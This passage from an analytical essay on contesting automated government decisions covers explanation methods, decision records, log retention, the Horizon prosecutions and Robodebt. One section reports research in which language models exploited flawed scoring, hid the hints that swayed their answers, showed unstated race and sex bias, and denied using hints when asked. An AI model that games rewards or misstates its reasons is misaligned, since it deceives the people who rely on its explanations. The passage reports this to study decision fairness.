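The Constitutional Council's 2018 ruling also barred decisions based solely on an algorithm if the authority cannot disclose how it works without revealing certain protected secrets, such as national security secrets. Under the ruling's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules, a city could train a model once, or retrain it every year and have staff test and approve each version, but it could not let a model adjust itself after every case. This limit doesn't guarantee an explanation, because a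 model with 300 inputs may be just as hard to explain after the city has frozen it.

### Three meanings of a right decision

None of these rules specifies what would prove a refusal wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, tried to answer that question without disputing the authority's own goals or its cut-off. They distinguish three things, which look like this in the housing case:

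- *The decision that is right in fact.* The city refuses the applicant only if she really is ineligible.
- *The decision that is right given the data.* Let x be her true details and p(x) the share of people with those details who are ineligible. The city refuses her if p(x) is above the cut-off of 0.50.
- *The decision actually made.* The city has only its recorded details about her and its model's estimate of the share. It refuses her if that estimate is above 0.50.

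If p(x) really is 0.62, refusing her is right given the data, but still wrong if she is one of the 38 in 100 who qualify. The decision can also be wrong because the model estimates p(x) badly or her record contains false details.

Nobody can observe p(x), and a bank cannot know in advance whether a borrower will repay. But the city can often check from the applicant's payslips and tenancy agreement whether she meets the conditions, so a person contesting a benefit decision can aim for the factually correct result.

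Recourse cannot help her do that, because it describes how she could become eligible, and she needs to show that she already was.

### Explanations that find an error nearby

Engineers have several methods for explaining a single result from a model that is hard to interpret. Many lawyers and computer scientists have hoped that people could combine these explanations with common sense to identify a model's mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three of the methods and proved that, even when the common sense is correct, combining it with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

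A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the input that would have reversed the result. Researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. That looks absurd, since two almost identical applications should get the same answer and a larger loan is usually riskier. One of the two results must be wrong, but perhaps the model should have rejected both applications.

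LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on them and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula gives each input a weight, which shows whether it pushed the score up or down for data similar to that person's. For the same borrower, LIME gave loan size a positive weight, so asking for a larger loan seemed to help.

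A weight with the wrong sign is weaker evidence than the strange counterfactual. One of the researchers' constructed examples, put in housing terms, shows why. Suppose the true share of ineligible people rises with income, but around this applicant the model's estimate falls with it. For her the true share is 0.60 and the model's estimate is 0.80. The model has the direction of the relationship wrong, but both figures are above 0.50 for her and for everyone with data close to hers, so all of these refusals are right given the data.

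An anchor is a rule that fixes a model's result almost regardless of other facts, so people with a certain bank account status and a loan of more than 31 months might be rejected whatever their other circumstances, with few exceptions. In a second, smaller tree, that rule fitted 83 of the training records, and the model rejected them all. Suppose a loan officer believes that people with good savings should get long loans. Ten of the training records fitted both the model's rule and the officer's. If the officer is right, the model wrongly rejects some people, but a rejected person who doesn't fit both rules has learned nothing certain about her own case.

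Someone inside the overlap has a good argument, but it comes from the officer's rule, not the anchor. This matters for benefits because statutes often contain rules that settle the question. If the law grants the allowance to every tenant whose income is below a certain amount, an applicant who proves that hers is lower wins, whichever rule the model follows.

These methods are still useful to an inspector, who wants to find errors anywhere in the model. They are less useful to an applicant. Almost every model makes a mistake on a case similar to somebody's, so proving that it makes one on a case similar to hers gives the city little reason to reverse its decision.

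### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

The researchers identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an authority by its own standards.

Models that are equally accurate overall can give different outputs for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves choices that have little to do with its quality, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the city repeats the training 100 times, changing only such choices, and gets 100 equally accurate models. On the applicant's data, 63 produce a refusal and 37 produce a grant.

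The split gives a lower bound on the chance of error. If refusing her is right given the data, 37% of the models are wrong about her. If paying her is right, 63% are wrong. So whichever is right, the chance that a model drawn at random from this process gets her case wrong is estimated to be at least

min(0.63, 0.37) = 0.37.

This assumes that the city's data about her are correct, that the 100 models are a fair sample of what the process could have produced, and that the city has no good reason to trust its own model more than the others. With only 100 models, the estimate could easily be off by nine or ten points.

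The 37% is a lower bound on how often models from this process fail on her case, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusing her is right, the city's model is one of the 63 that got it right. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove much either, because they learned from the same old files. If officials had wrongly refused people like her for years, all 100 might wrongly refuse her too, and the bound would be zero.

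Freiesleben and colleagues think multiplicity can be enough to overturn a decision. That seems too strong for a 63 to 37 split alone, since most of the models still produce a refusal, and paying everyone in her position would in effect raise the cut-off without announcing it. But a split is a very good reason for an official to look at her documents. The spread of the scores also matters. If the 100 scores cluster around 0.50, her data leave the question open. If they range from 0.20 to 0.90, the city probably has too few past cases like hers and should not rely on the model for her at all.

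Suppose instead that a clerk typed the applicant's monthly income as 2,100 when it is 1,200. Her score is 0.62 with the wrong figure and 0.31 with the correct one. Her payslips prove the mistake, so the city can no longer defend the refusal without rejecting the score its own model gives for her true income.

For this she needs to see the data, and she also needs to know whether the mistake changed the result. If the correct income had brought her score down only to 0.55, the city would have to fix the record but could still refuse her. The researchers therefore want people to have "what-if access", which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see what the model returns. An official could do this for her at a counter in a few minutes.

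**Facts missing from the data.** Suppose the income of 2,100 is correct, but it includes overtime that ended last week when a colleague came back from sick leave. The model has no field for that change. The refusal may be right given the data but wrong given the new fact. The researchers prove that if estimates are as good as the available information allows, adding information never increases the expected number of errors. Their proof counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, so it fits a cut-off of 0.50. A city with a different cut-off would have to weight the errors accordingly.

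This evidence can come closest to showing what is factually correct, but it is also the hardest to use. The model has no field for the overtime, so the applicant must explain to a person why it matters. That person must be free to agree with her, and the South African rule against new evidence on appeal denied officials that freedom.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is convincing for a person's own data, because Article 15 grants access to them. It is fairly good for new facts, since Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view, although that clause does not cover most decisions by public authorities. It is much weaker for multiplicity, because the Court of Justice of the European Union referred to the procedure *actually applied*, and the city did not apply the other 99 models to the applicant.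 A legislature that wanted people to have this information would probably have to require it explicitly, and only an authority that controls the training could produce it.

### What a few good questions can do

Counterfactuals look better if their purpose is to get a decision reviewed rather than overturned. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which should be enough to prompt a review. They use the lower standard and examine how well counterfactuals meet it for different kinds of mistake.

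Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. If he could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would have the start of a case, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered his result and had little to do with the work. Other counterfactuals would need less supporting evidence. For example, an authority could hardly defend a model that would have granted an allowance if the applicant had been white.

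But she would have to be told that particular counterfactual, and many are true at once. The city could truthfully tell her that she would have got the allowance with a lower income or a longer tenancy, and never mention race. Demanding the smallest change that would have reversed the result wouldn't solve this, because the most revealing change may not be the smallest. A model may also treat a person no differently for being white, or for being a man, but still treat her differently for being neither. With five such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of characteristics to test.

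Counterfactuals are less helpful when a model works well in general but not for a particular person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" could expose the mistake only to someone who knows about iron, anaemia and thalassemia.

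Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to reveal false data. If the city told the housing applicant that she would have received the allowance with an income below 1,500, and her income was already below that, she would realise that it had the wrong figure. If it told her only that she would have received the allowance after two more years at the same address, she would not learn of the error. Showing her the record is easier and more likely to reveal the mistake.

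Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, several times, with the help of a case worker who knows the system and the law. The applicant could then test her suspicions, and the city could not choose the most harmless explanation for her. Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions must be limited, because enough answers can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. People who learn how the model works may also adjust their applications to suit it, and people who are already well off tend to be better at that.

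The researchers do not estimate the cost of case workers. A city could reduce it by first sending every refused applicant her record, then letting only those who still dispute the result question the model. The proposal also assumes full automation. If an official signed the refusal, the applicant also needs to know how the official interpreted the score, which she cannot learn by questioning the model.

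### Whether a language model's reasons are its own

The explanations discussed so far come from testing a model. A language model can produce reasons more quickly, because it can write a fluent justification for any decision. When a risk model scores the applicant and a language model drafts the letter from the score and the file, the language model has no access to how the score was produced, so its reasons are guesses. If the language model instead reads the file and recommends the refusal itself, its stated reasons might be the real ones, and researchers have tested how often they are.

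In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. They also trained models on six tasks with flawed scoring. The models exploited the flaws in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the tasks they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

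In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the question the other way round. Models sometimes answered yes both times, or no both times, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. This happened systematically in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These are percentages of all the pairs asked, whereas Chen's are percentages of only the cases in which the researchers already knew something had swayed the model.

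The experiment closest to an official decision concerns job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, and a rejected candidate who read it would have found ordinary remarks about experience and skills.

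The evaluation organisation METR (2025) got a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which repeated the test with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint. So written reasoning is more reliable when a task is hard enough to need it. This is little reassurance here, because a model can act on a prejudice about an address or a surname without working anything out. Asking the model afterwards may not help either. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) found that models denied relying on hints even when asked directly, although the experiments showed that they had used them.

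Most of these experiments used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced, and none involved a benefits office. The rates may be quite different for a model a city would use today. But the city cannot assume they are lower, and it cannot check by reading the letters, since a false reason can be as well written as a true one.

This is a legal problem under the GDPR as well as a technical one, because a reason that had nothing to do with the result does not describe the procedure actually applied, however sensible it sounds. No language model was involved in CK's case, but the explanation she received still didn't match her rating.

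A national duty to give reasons may be easier to satisfy, since judges do not usually investigate what officials were thinking. If an official reads the draft, checks it against the file and honestly adopts the reasons, the letter may well be lawful.

The applicant could still find the refusal impossible to contest, because the reasons she is given may be plausible without having affected it. Suppose the letter cites the arrears, and she proves that they belong to the previous tenant. The city removes them, runs the language model again and gets another refusal, this time with a letter about her income. If she disproves that as well, a third letter may cite her short tenancy.

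The city can test for this before it sends the first letter, much as Caputo suggests, but it should run the file several times with and without the arrears because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs with the arrears and 17 of 20 without them, the arrears made almost no difference, so the letter should not give them as the reason. If it refuses in only 3 of 20 runs without them, the letter would be broadly right to do so. The test works less well when several facts matter together, since removing any one of them may change nothing.

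The law could also hold the city to the reason in its letter. If the applicant disproved that reason, the refusal would no longer stand. The city would then have to pay her or have an official examine the whole file and make a new decision, which she could also appeal. Some ineligible people would receive money for a while because the city had given a bad reason, but the city could avoid that by getting its reasons right. The applicant would not have to find out how the language model worked.

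For a benefit with fixed conditions, the safest arrangement is probably for an official to decide which condition the applicant fails and cite the document that shows it. A language model could then write a letter explaining this in plain words, and a second official could check it against the file in a minute. The letter would tell the applicant about an income figure or a debt, which she could disprove with a payslip or a tenancy agreement.

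## What records the state must keep

The applicant can disprove an income figure or a debt only if the city can still show which one it used. Suppose the city refuses her in January and she appeals in May. By then it has updated its rent database, so the arrears no longer appear against her flat, and it has retrained the model. An official runs her application again and gets a score of 0.44, which does not explain the refusal in January. If a tribunal decides the case afresh, she may still win with her payslips and tenancy agreement. If she has to show that the city made a mistake, as in judicial review, she has no record of it to rely on. The city has also lost its best evidence of which other flats have the same problem.

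Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, argues that missing documentation in effect moves the burden of proof to the citizen, who must find the fault in a process she cannot see. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported in 2023 that the government units it audited lacked full technical documentation of their algorithms and any way of checking that they worked correctly. Szot proposes requiring authorities to put an "Algorithm Card" in the case file, giving the system's purpose, the data it uses, an outline of its logic, its version number and its error rates. The authority would have to prove that the system worked properly, and a court could treat a missing card as a serious procedural flaw.

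It seems right to put the burden on the authority, since only it could have kept the records. But the card mostly describes the system, so it would be much the same for everyone the city refused and would not mention the previous tenant's arrears. The applicant also needs a decision record that lets someone reconstruct her case from the stored data, model version, output and human steps.

### What to store for each kind of system

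A program that applies fixed rules needs the shortest record: the facts it used, their sources and the version of the rule. Anyone can then repeat the calculation by hand. The version matters because limits change. As South Africa lowered and then raised the income limit for its distress grant, someone with R500 a month could qualify, stop qualifying and qualify again without any change in her income. A record that lists each bank deposit, and not only the total, would also let an applicant point out that one of them was her sister's wages.

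For a risk score, the city should store every value the model received, where each came from, the model version, the cut-off and the score. The values the model received can differ from those in the file. If an applicant leaves a field blank and the software fills in the average income of $1,800, the record should show the $1,800 and that the software supplied it. A version number is useless unless the city also keeps a copy of that version. An engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, adds identifiers for datasets and training runs, which let engineers trace a model back to its training data. Applicants will rarely need these identifiers, but an inspector who finds the same fault in 30 refusals will need them.

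A language model needs the longest record:

- the model version, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name;
- the instructions the authority gave it;
- the documents it looked up, as they read that day;
- the settings that control how much chance affects the text;
- the full output;
- the official's edits.

If the summary of an asylum interview leaves out a beating that the claimant described, a record of the model's original summary and any later edits shows whether the model omitted it or an official deleted it. The Home Office would have to fix the model's mistake in the software and the official's mistake by training staff.

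An assistant like GOV.UK Chat could let the user keep the record herself by offering her a copy of each answer, with the date and a code the department can use to confirm that the copy is genuine. The parent who missed a deadline would not have to rely on a screenshot, and the department would not have to store her questions.

### A record of the housing refusal

Suppose a risk model scored a housing application, an official signed the refusal and a language model drafted the letter. The applicant complains that the arrears held against her are not hers, that the city did not use the model and cut-off score it had approved, and that the official signed without considering her case.

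| Entry | What the record contains | Complaint it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,200 a month, from the tax office, fetched on 8 January | Wrong facts |
| Arrears | $1,900, from the city's rent database, matched by address and not by name; debt dates from 2023 | Wrong facts |
| Start of tenancy | 1 December 2025, from her application | Wrong facts |
| Model | Version 4.2, approved in November, with a digital fingerprint of the stored copy | Wrong model |
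| Cut-off | 0.50, in force since 1 January | Wrong model |
| Score | 0.62, calculated on 8 January at 09:15 | Wrong model |
| Official's steps | Opened the case on 9 January at 14:02, looked at the score, did not open the tenancy agreement, signed at 14:03 | No real review |
| Official's reason | "Agree with score" | No real review |
| Letter | Drafting model and version, instructions, draft, edits (none), final text | Wrong facts; no real review |

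She wins on the facts, because a debt from 2023 cannot belong to someone who moved in at the end of 2025. The city can also see from the words "matched by address" how the mistake happened and where to look for others.

Her complaint about the model fails because an expert can load the stored copy of version 4.2, check its fingerprint, enter the recorded values and get 0.62 again. A good record also helps the city, which can use it to answer a mistaken complaint in a few minutes.

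The complaint about the review is harder to settle. One minute may be enough for a simple file, but the city will struggle to claim that an official who never opened the tenancy agreement was meaningfully involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people and systems share the work. The housing record supports that argument, since it would contain almost nothing about the review without the rows on the official's steps and reason.

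### Why running the model again is not enough

For a risk model like this one, the city can keep only the model and its inputs, then rerun the model if somebody complains. The score will be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. This usually doesn't work for a language model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It estimates how likely each possible next token is and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

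*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

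Rounding can make a model produce different text from the same request. Suppose a computer can keep only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time it adds a 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

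The wording of a refusal letter written by a model can depend on how many other people were using the server. This is usually harmless, but it could matter if the model recommends the decision itself and "refuse" and "grant" are almost equally likely.

The experiment also shows that a rerun is a poor substitute for a stored text. If pᵢ is the share of runs that produce text i, the chance that a rerun matches the original is the sum of all the pᵢ². That sum cannot exceed the largest share, which was 0.078, so fewer than 8 reruns in 100 would reproduce the original text. Short letters would match more often than these 1,000-token texts because they have fewer places to diverge.

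The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version. That delay would matter little to a city that sends 1,000 refusals a year, but the city would need control of the server, which it rarely has when it rents the model. Different chips or software can also change the result, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time a court hears the case.

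A 500-word letter takes up about 3 kilobytes, so storing the text is much easier than recreating it. Rerunning the model is still the right way to find out whether it would have refused her without the arrears, but a rerun can't establish what the city sent her.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention helping a person contest a result. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes some police face recognition. Those logs must include details such as the data that led to a match and the people who checked it. For a system that assesses benefit claims, the logging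 only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a developer could argue that recording only a score and a time is enough.

These duties will not apply to benefit systems until December 2027, and they will probably never apply to a purely rule-based program like BOSCO.

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 is broader, requiring public bodies to make their use of AI traceable whatever the level of risk. Ferrari Zumbini reads this as requiring them to document when and how they used an algorithm in a procedure, what data it processed and what intermediate results it produced. That would cover most of the housing record. But Article 14 does not list these items or say how long public bodies must keep them, so its effect will depend largely on how Italian courts interpret "traceability".

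Estonia's public databases exchange data through a system called X-Road, which logs every access and links it to a lawful purpose. The law also forbids authorities to store the same information in more than one database, which makes an office less likely to rely on an outdated copy. If the housing office had fetched the arrears through X-Road, the log would show when it did so and from which register. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that algorithmic operations in Estonia always leave a trail from which someone can reconstruct the process. That seems too strong for a learned model, because a log of data exchanges does not show what the model did with the data.

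The UK has no law that requires logs of automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini thinks that data protection law and the principle of fairness still oblige authorities to keep enough information to explain a result. She adds that they have a practical reason to do so, since they may have to defend the decision in court. That reason is weak for a department that people seldom sue.

### Six months and the time to appeal

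Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require the developer and the authority using the system to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Many people have longer than that to start a challenge. The Act does not bind British or American authorities, but under the time limits that apply there, a city that deleted everything after six months could destroy records while people still had time to bring a challenge.

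| Challenge | Time to start it | What happens to the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review in England | Three months | They still exist when she applies |
| Asking for reconsideration of a British benefit decision | One month, or up to 13 months with a good reason for the delay | They are gone for the last seven months |
| Objecting to a decision in Germany | One month, or a year if the letter did not explain how to object | They are gone for the second half of the year |
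| Claim under the UK's Human Rights Act | One year | They are gone for the second half of the year |
| Federal due process claim in Texas or Idaho | Two years | They are gone for the last 18 months |
| Compensation under UK data protection law | Six years | They are gone for the last five and a half years |

People who have longer to object often need the records most. In Germany, for example, people get a year to object if the authority failed to tell them how.

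Even someone who appeals on time can lose the evidence if the hearing is a year later and nobody has stopped the automatic deletion. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim, but she has to know the data exist and ask before the city deletes them. Some evidence also concerns other people, like the scores the expert in CK's case wanted to compare with hers.

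Six months is only a minimum, and a period "appropriate" to a system for deciding benefit claims arguably has to cover the time people have to contest the decisions. It would be simpler for the city to store the decision record in the applicant's case file, which it probably keeps for years anyway, than in the software's logs. It should keep each model version for as long as any case file refers to it. The AI Act already requires developers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, so long storage is not unusual.

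### The Horizon convictions

Records can also do harm if courts trust them too readily. Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures. The software was faulty, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions at once.

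English law had made it easier to use such figures. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer document as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

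A sub-postmaster had almost no way to show that Horizon was unreliable, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data, but the trial went ahead and the jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. The legal presumption that computers work correctly was therefore only part of the cause, but it let the Post Office win without producing those records.

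Some peers want to bring back section 69. The amendment they proposed in February, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have made prosecutors reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. That would help, but section 69 was in force for most of the 1990s, when the Post Office was already prosecuting people over figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program. The Post Office could probably also have found a witness to vouch for Horizon. Seeing the software's error reports, update records and details of remote access would help a defendant more. Remote access mattered in the Horizon cases because Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts from outside the branch.

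Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing, and India has a strict procedure for authenticating it. According to Westminster Brief, he added that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The peers withdrew their amendment that day after the minister said she would deal with the problem through court rules. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) include a warning of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The drafts concern compliance with existing rules on hearsay and computer evidence, and the presumption that computers work correctly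 remained in place.

The committee's worry is reasonable for a speed camera or a text message, but much weaker for software that produces an accusation, such as a program that flags fraud. If a city prosecuted the housing applicant for concealing arrears, an English criminal court would start by presuming that the city's software had worked properly. She would find that presumption very hard to rebut if the record contained only "0.62, refused". The authority should therefore also keep a list of the system's known faults, with the dates when staff found and fixed them, and let defendants see it.

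The Capture cases show who is harmed when records are lost. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter. He and others pieced together how it worked with the help of people who came forward. The Post Office is nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Authorities would have much more reason to keep their records if losing them meant having to prove that their software worked.

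### What it costs to keep records

Storing text and numbers costs little. If a city scores 10,000 applicants a year and keeps 20 kilobytes on each, it adds 200 megabytes a year, and six years of records would fit on a phone. Copies of small risk models add little. Large language models take up far more space, and a city can't copy one that it rents, so its contract should require the supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available for a fixed time. Building the record properly, linking it to the case file and protecting it probably cost more than storing it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that a fault in the English courts service's own software caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

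Privacy is a more serious problem. A full record of everyone the city has scored contains the incomes, debts and addresses of 10,000 people a year, including the 9,000 it paid, who will probably never complain. Someone could steal the records, or another department could request them for fraud investigations. The GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The city could keep full records of all refusals and a random sample of grants, which would still let an inspector compare the two. It could store them apart from the systems that staff use every day and allow access only for a challenge or an audit. Estonians can look up online which authorities have accessed their data, and the city could offer its applicants something similar.

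The applicant's record also contains information about the official who handled her case. The EU's Court of Justice weighed similar competing interests in 2023, when a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. It held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted the data, but normally not which employees had done so. A city could likewise give the applicant the official's steps and reasons without a name, and let a court see the name if it matters.

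Officials may also change how they decide when the software records what they do. In many systems an official can agree with a score with one click, but must write an explanation to override it. Overriding takes longer and leaves a written statement that a manager can hold against her if the applicant turns out to be ineligible. An official who is unsure will tend to agree, so a badly designed record can make automation bias worse.

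The city can avoid this by asking the official to name the document that convinced her, whether she refused or paid. "Agree with score" would not count as a reason. If this takes two minutes per case, 10,000 applications a year would require about 330 hours of work. Asking only for cases that the model had marked for refusal would reduce that to about 33 hours, but would miss the ineligible people whom the model had scored below 0.50. Managers should also avoid judging staff by how often they override the score, since an official who handles the most difficult files will probably do so more often than her colleagues.

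## Whether contesting corrects errors, and at what cost

A good record helps a person prove that the state made a mistake, but the state may keep making the same mistake. The best evidence comes from Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. People could challenge its debts free of charge before an independent tribunal. Hundreds won, but the government kept the scheme running.

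### How Robodebt created debts

Australia works out most benefits fortnight by fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how, between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with what she had reported at the time. If the figures differed, she had to explain why. If she did not, the department decided that she owed it money, which it could take from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

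Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in a year, all from a six-month job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the whole year, her pay is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the program calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in all. She owes nothing, but to prove it she must find payslips from an employer she may have left years ago. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

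The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each. Some of these people did owe money, and the later settlement has a category for those whose debts, once properly calculated, were at least as large as what the department had collected. Nobody has a reliable count of how many of the 433,000 owed nothing.

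### Why winning at the tribunal changed nothing

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could decide a case afresh, take new evidence and replace the department's decision with its own. That is most of what supporters of a right to contest ask for, and more than South Africa's grant applicants had. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why income averaging was unlawful. The tribunal rejected the method in 424 cases, according to a Royal Commission count that a minister cites in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

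Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the tribunal's decisions. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish them. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where the arguments would have become public, but it neither appealed nor changed its method. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who won and kept billing everyone else.

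Some officials never saw the rulings. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key decision, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is fewer than three a month per person, so the main obstacle was probably that nobody had the job of reading them for legal principles. The Royal Commission found no system for doing so in either of the departments responsible.

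The other checks were weaker because they could only make recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, and the minister used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped that report. Also in 2017, a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government refused.

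The government could not ignore a court, but even there an individual claim nearly failed to produce a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department withdrew her debt, which left the judge with nothing to decide. Leslie reports that British claimants' cases often end the same way. Lawyers for a second woman, Deanna Amato, kept her case alive by also claiming interest on the tax refund that the department had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and faced a class action.

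In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) credit the class action with the repayment of more than A$751 million and the withdrawal of over A$1 billion in debts. But the government announced most of the refunds in 2020, before the case reached trial, so Amato's win deserves part of the credit. The settlement approved in 2021 added about A$112 million. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission published thousands of documents they had never seen. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

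Most people who registered will receive a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750 unless they ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. Distributing the money could cost A$60 million, or about A$480 for each of the 125,000 registered claimants reported in The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The same report gives the government's total cost as more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

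This partly supports defenders of ordinary administrative law. Carney could see what was wrong using only the social security legislation and arithmetic, without a special law on algorithms. But the important failure was that there was no way under ordinary law to make the department apply his answer to the next person.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

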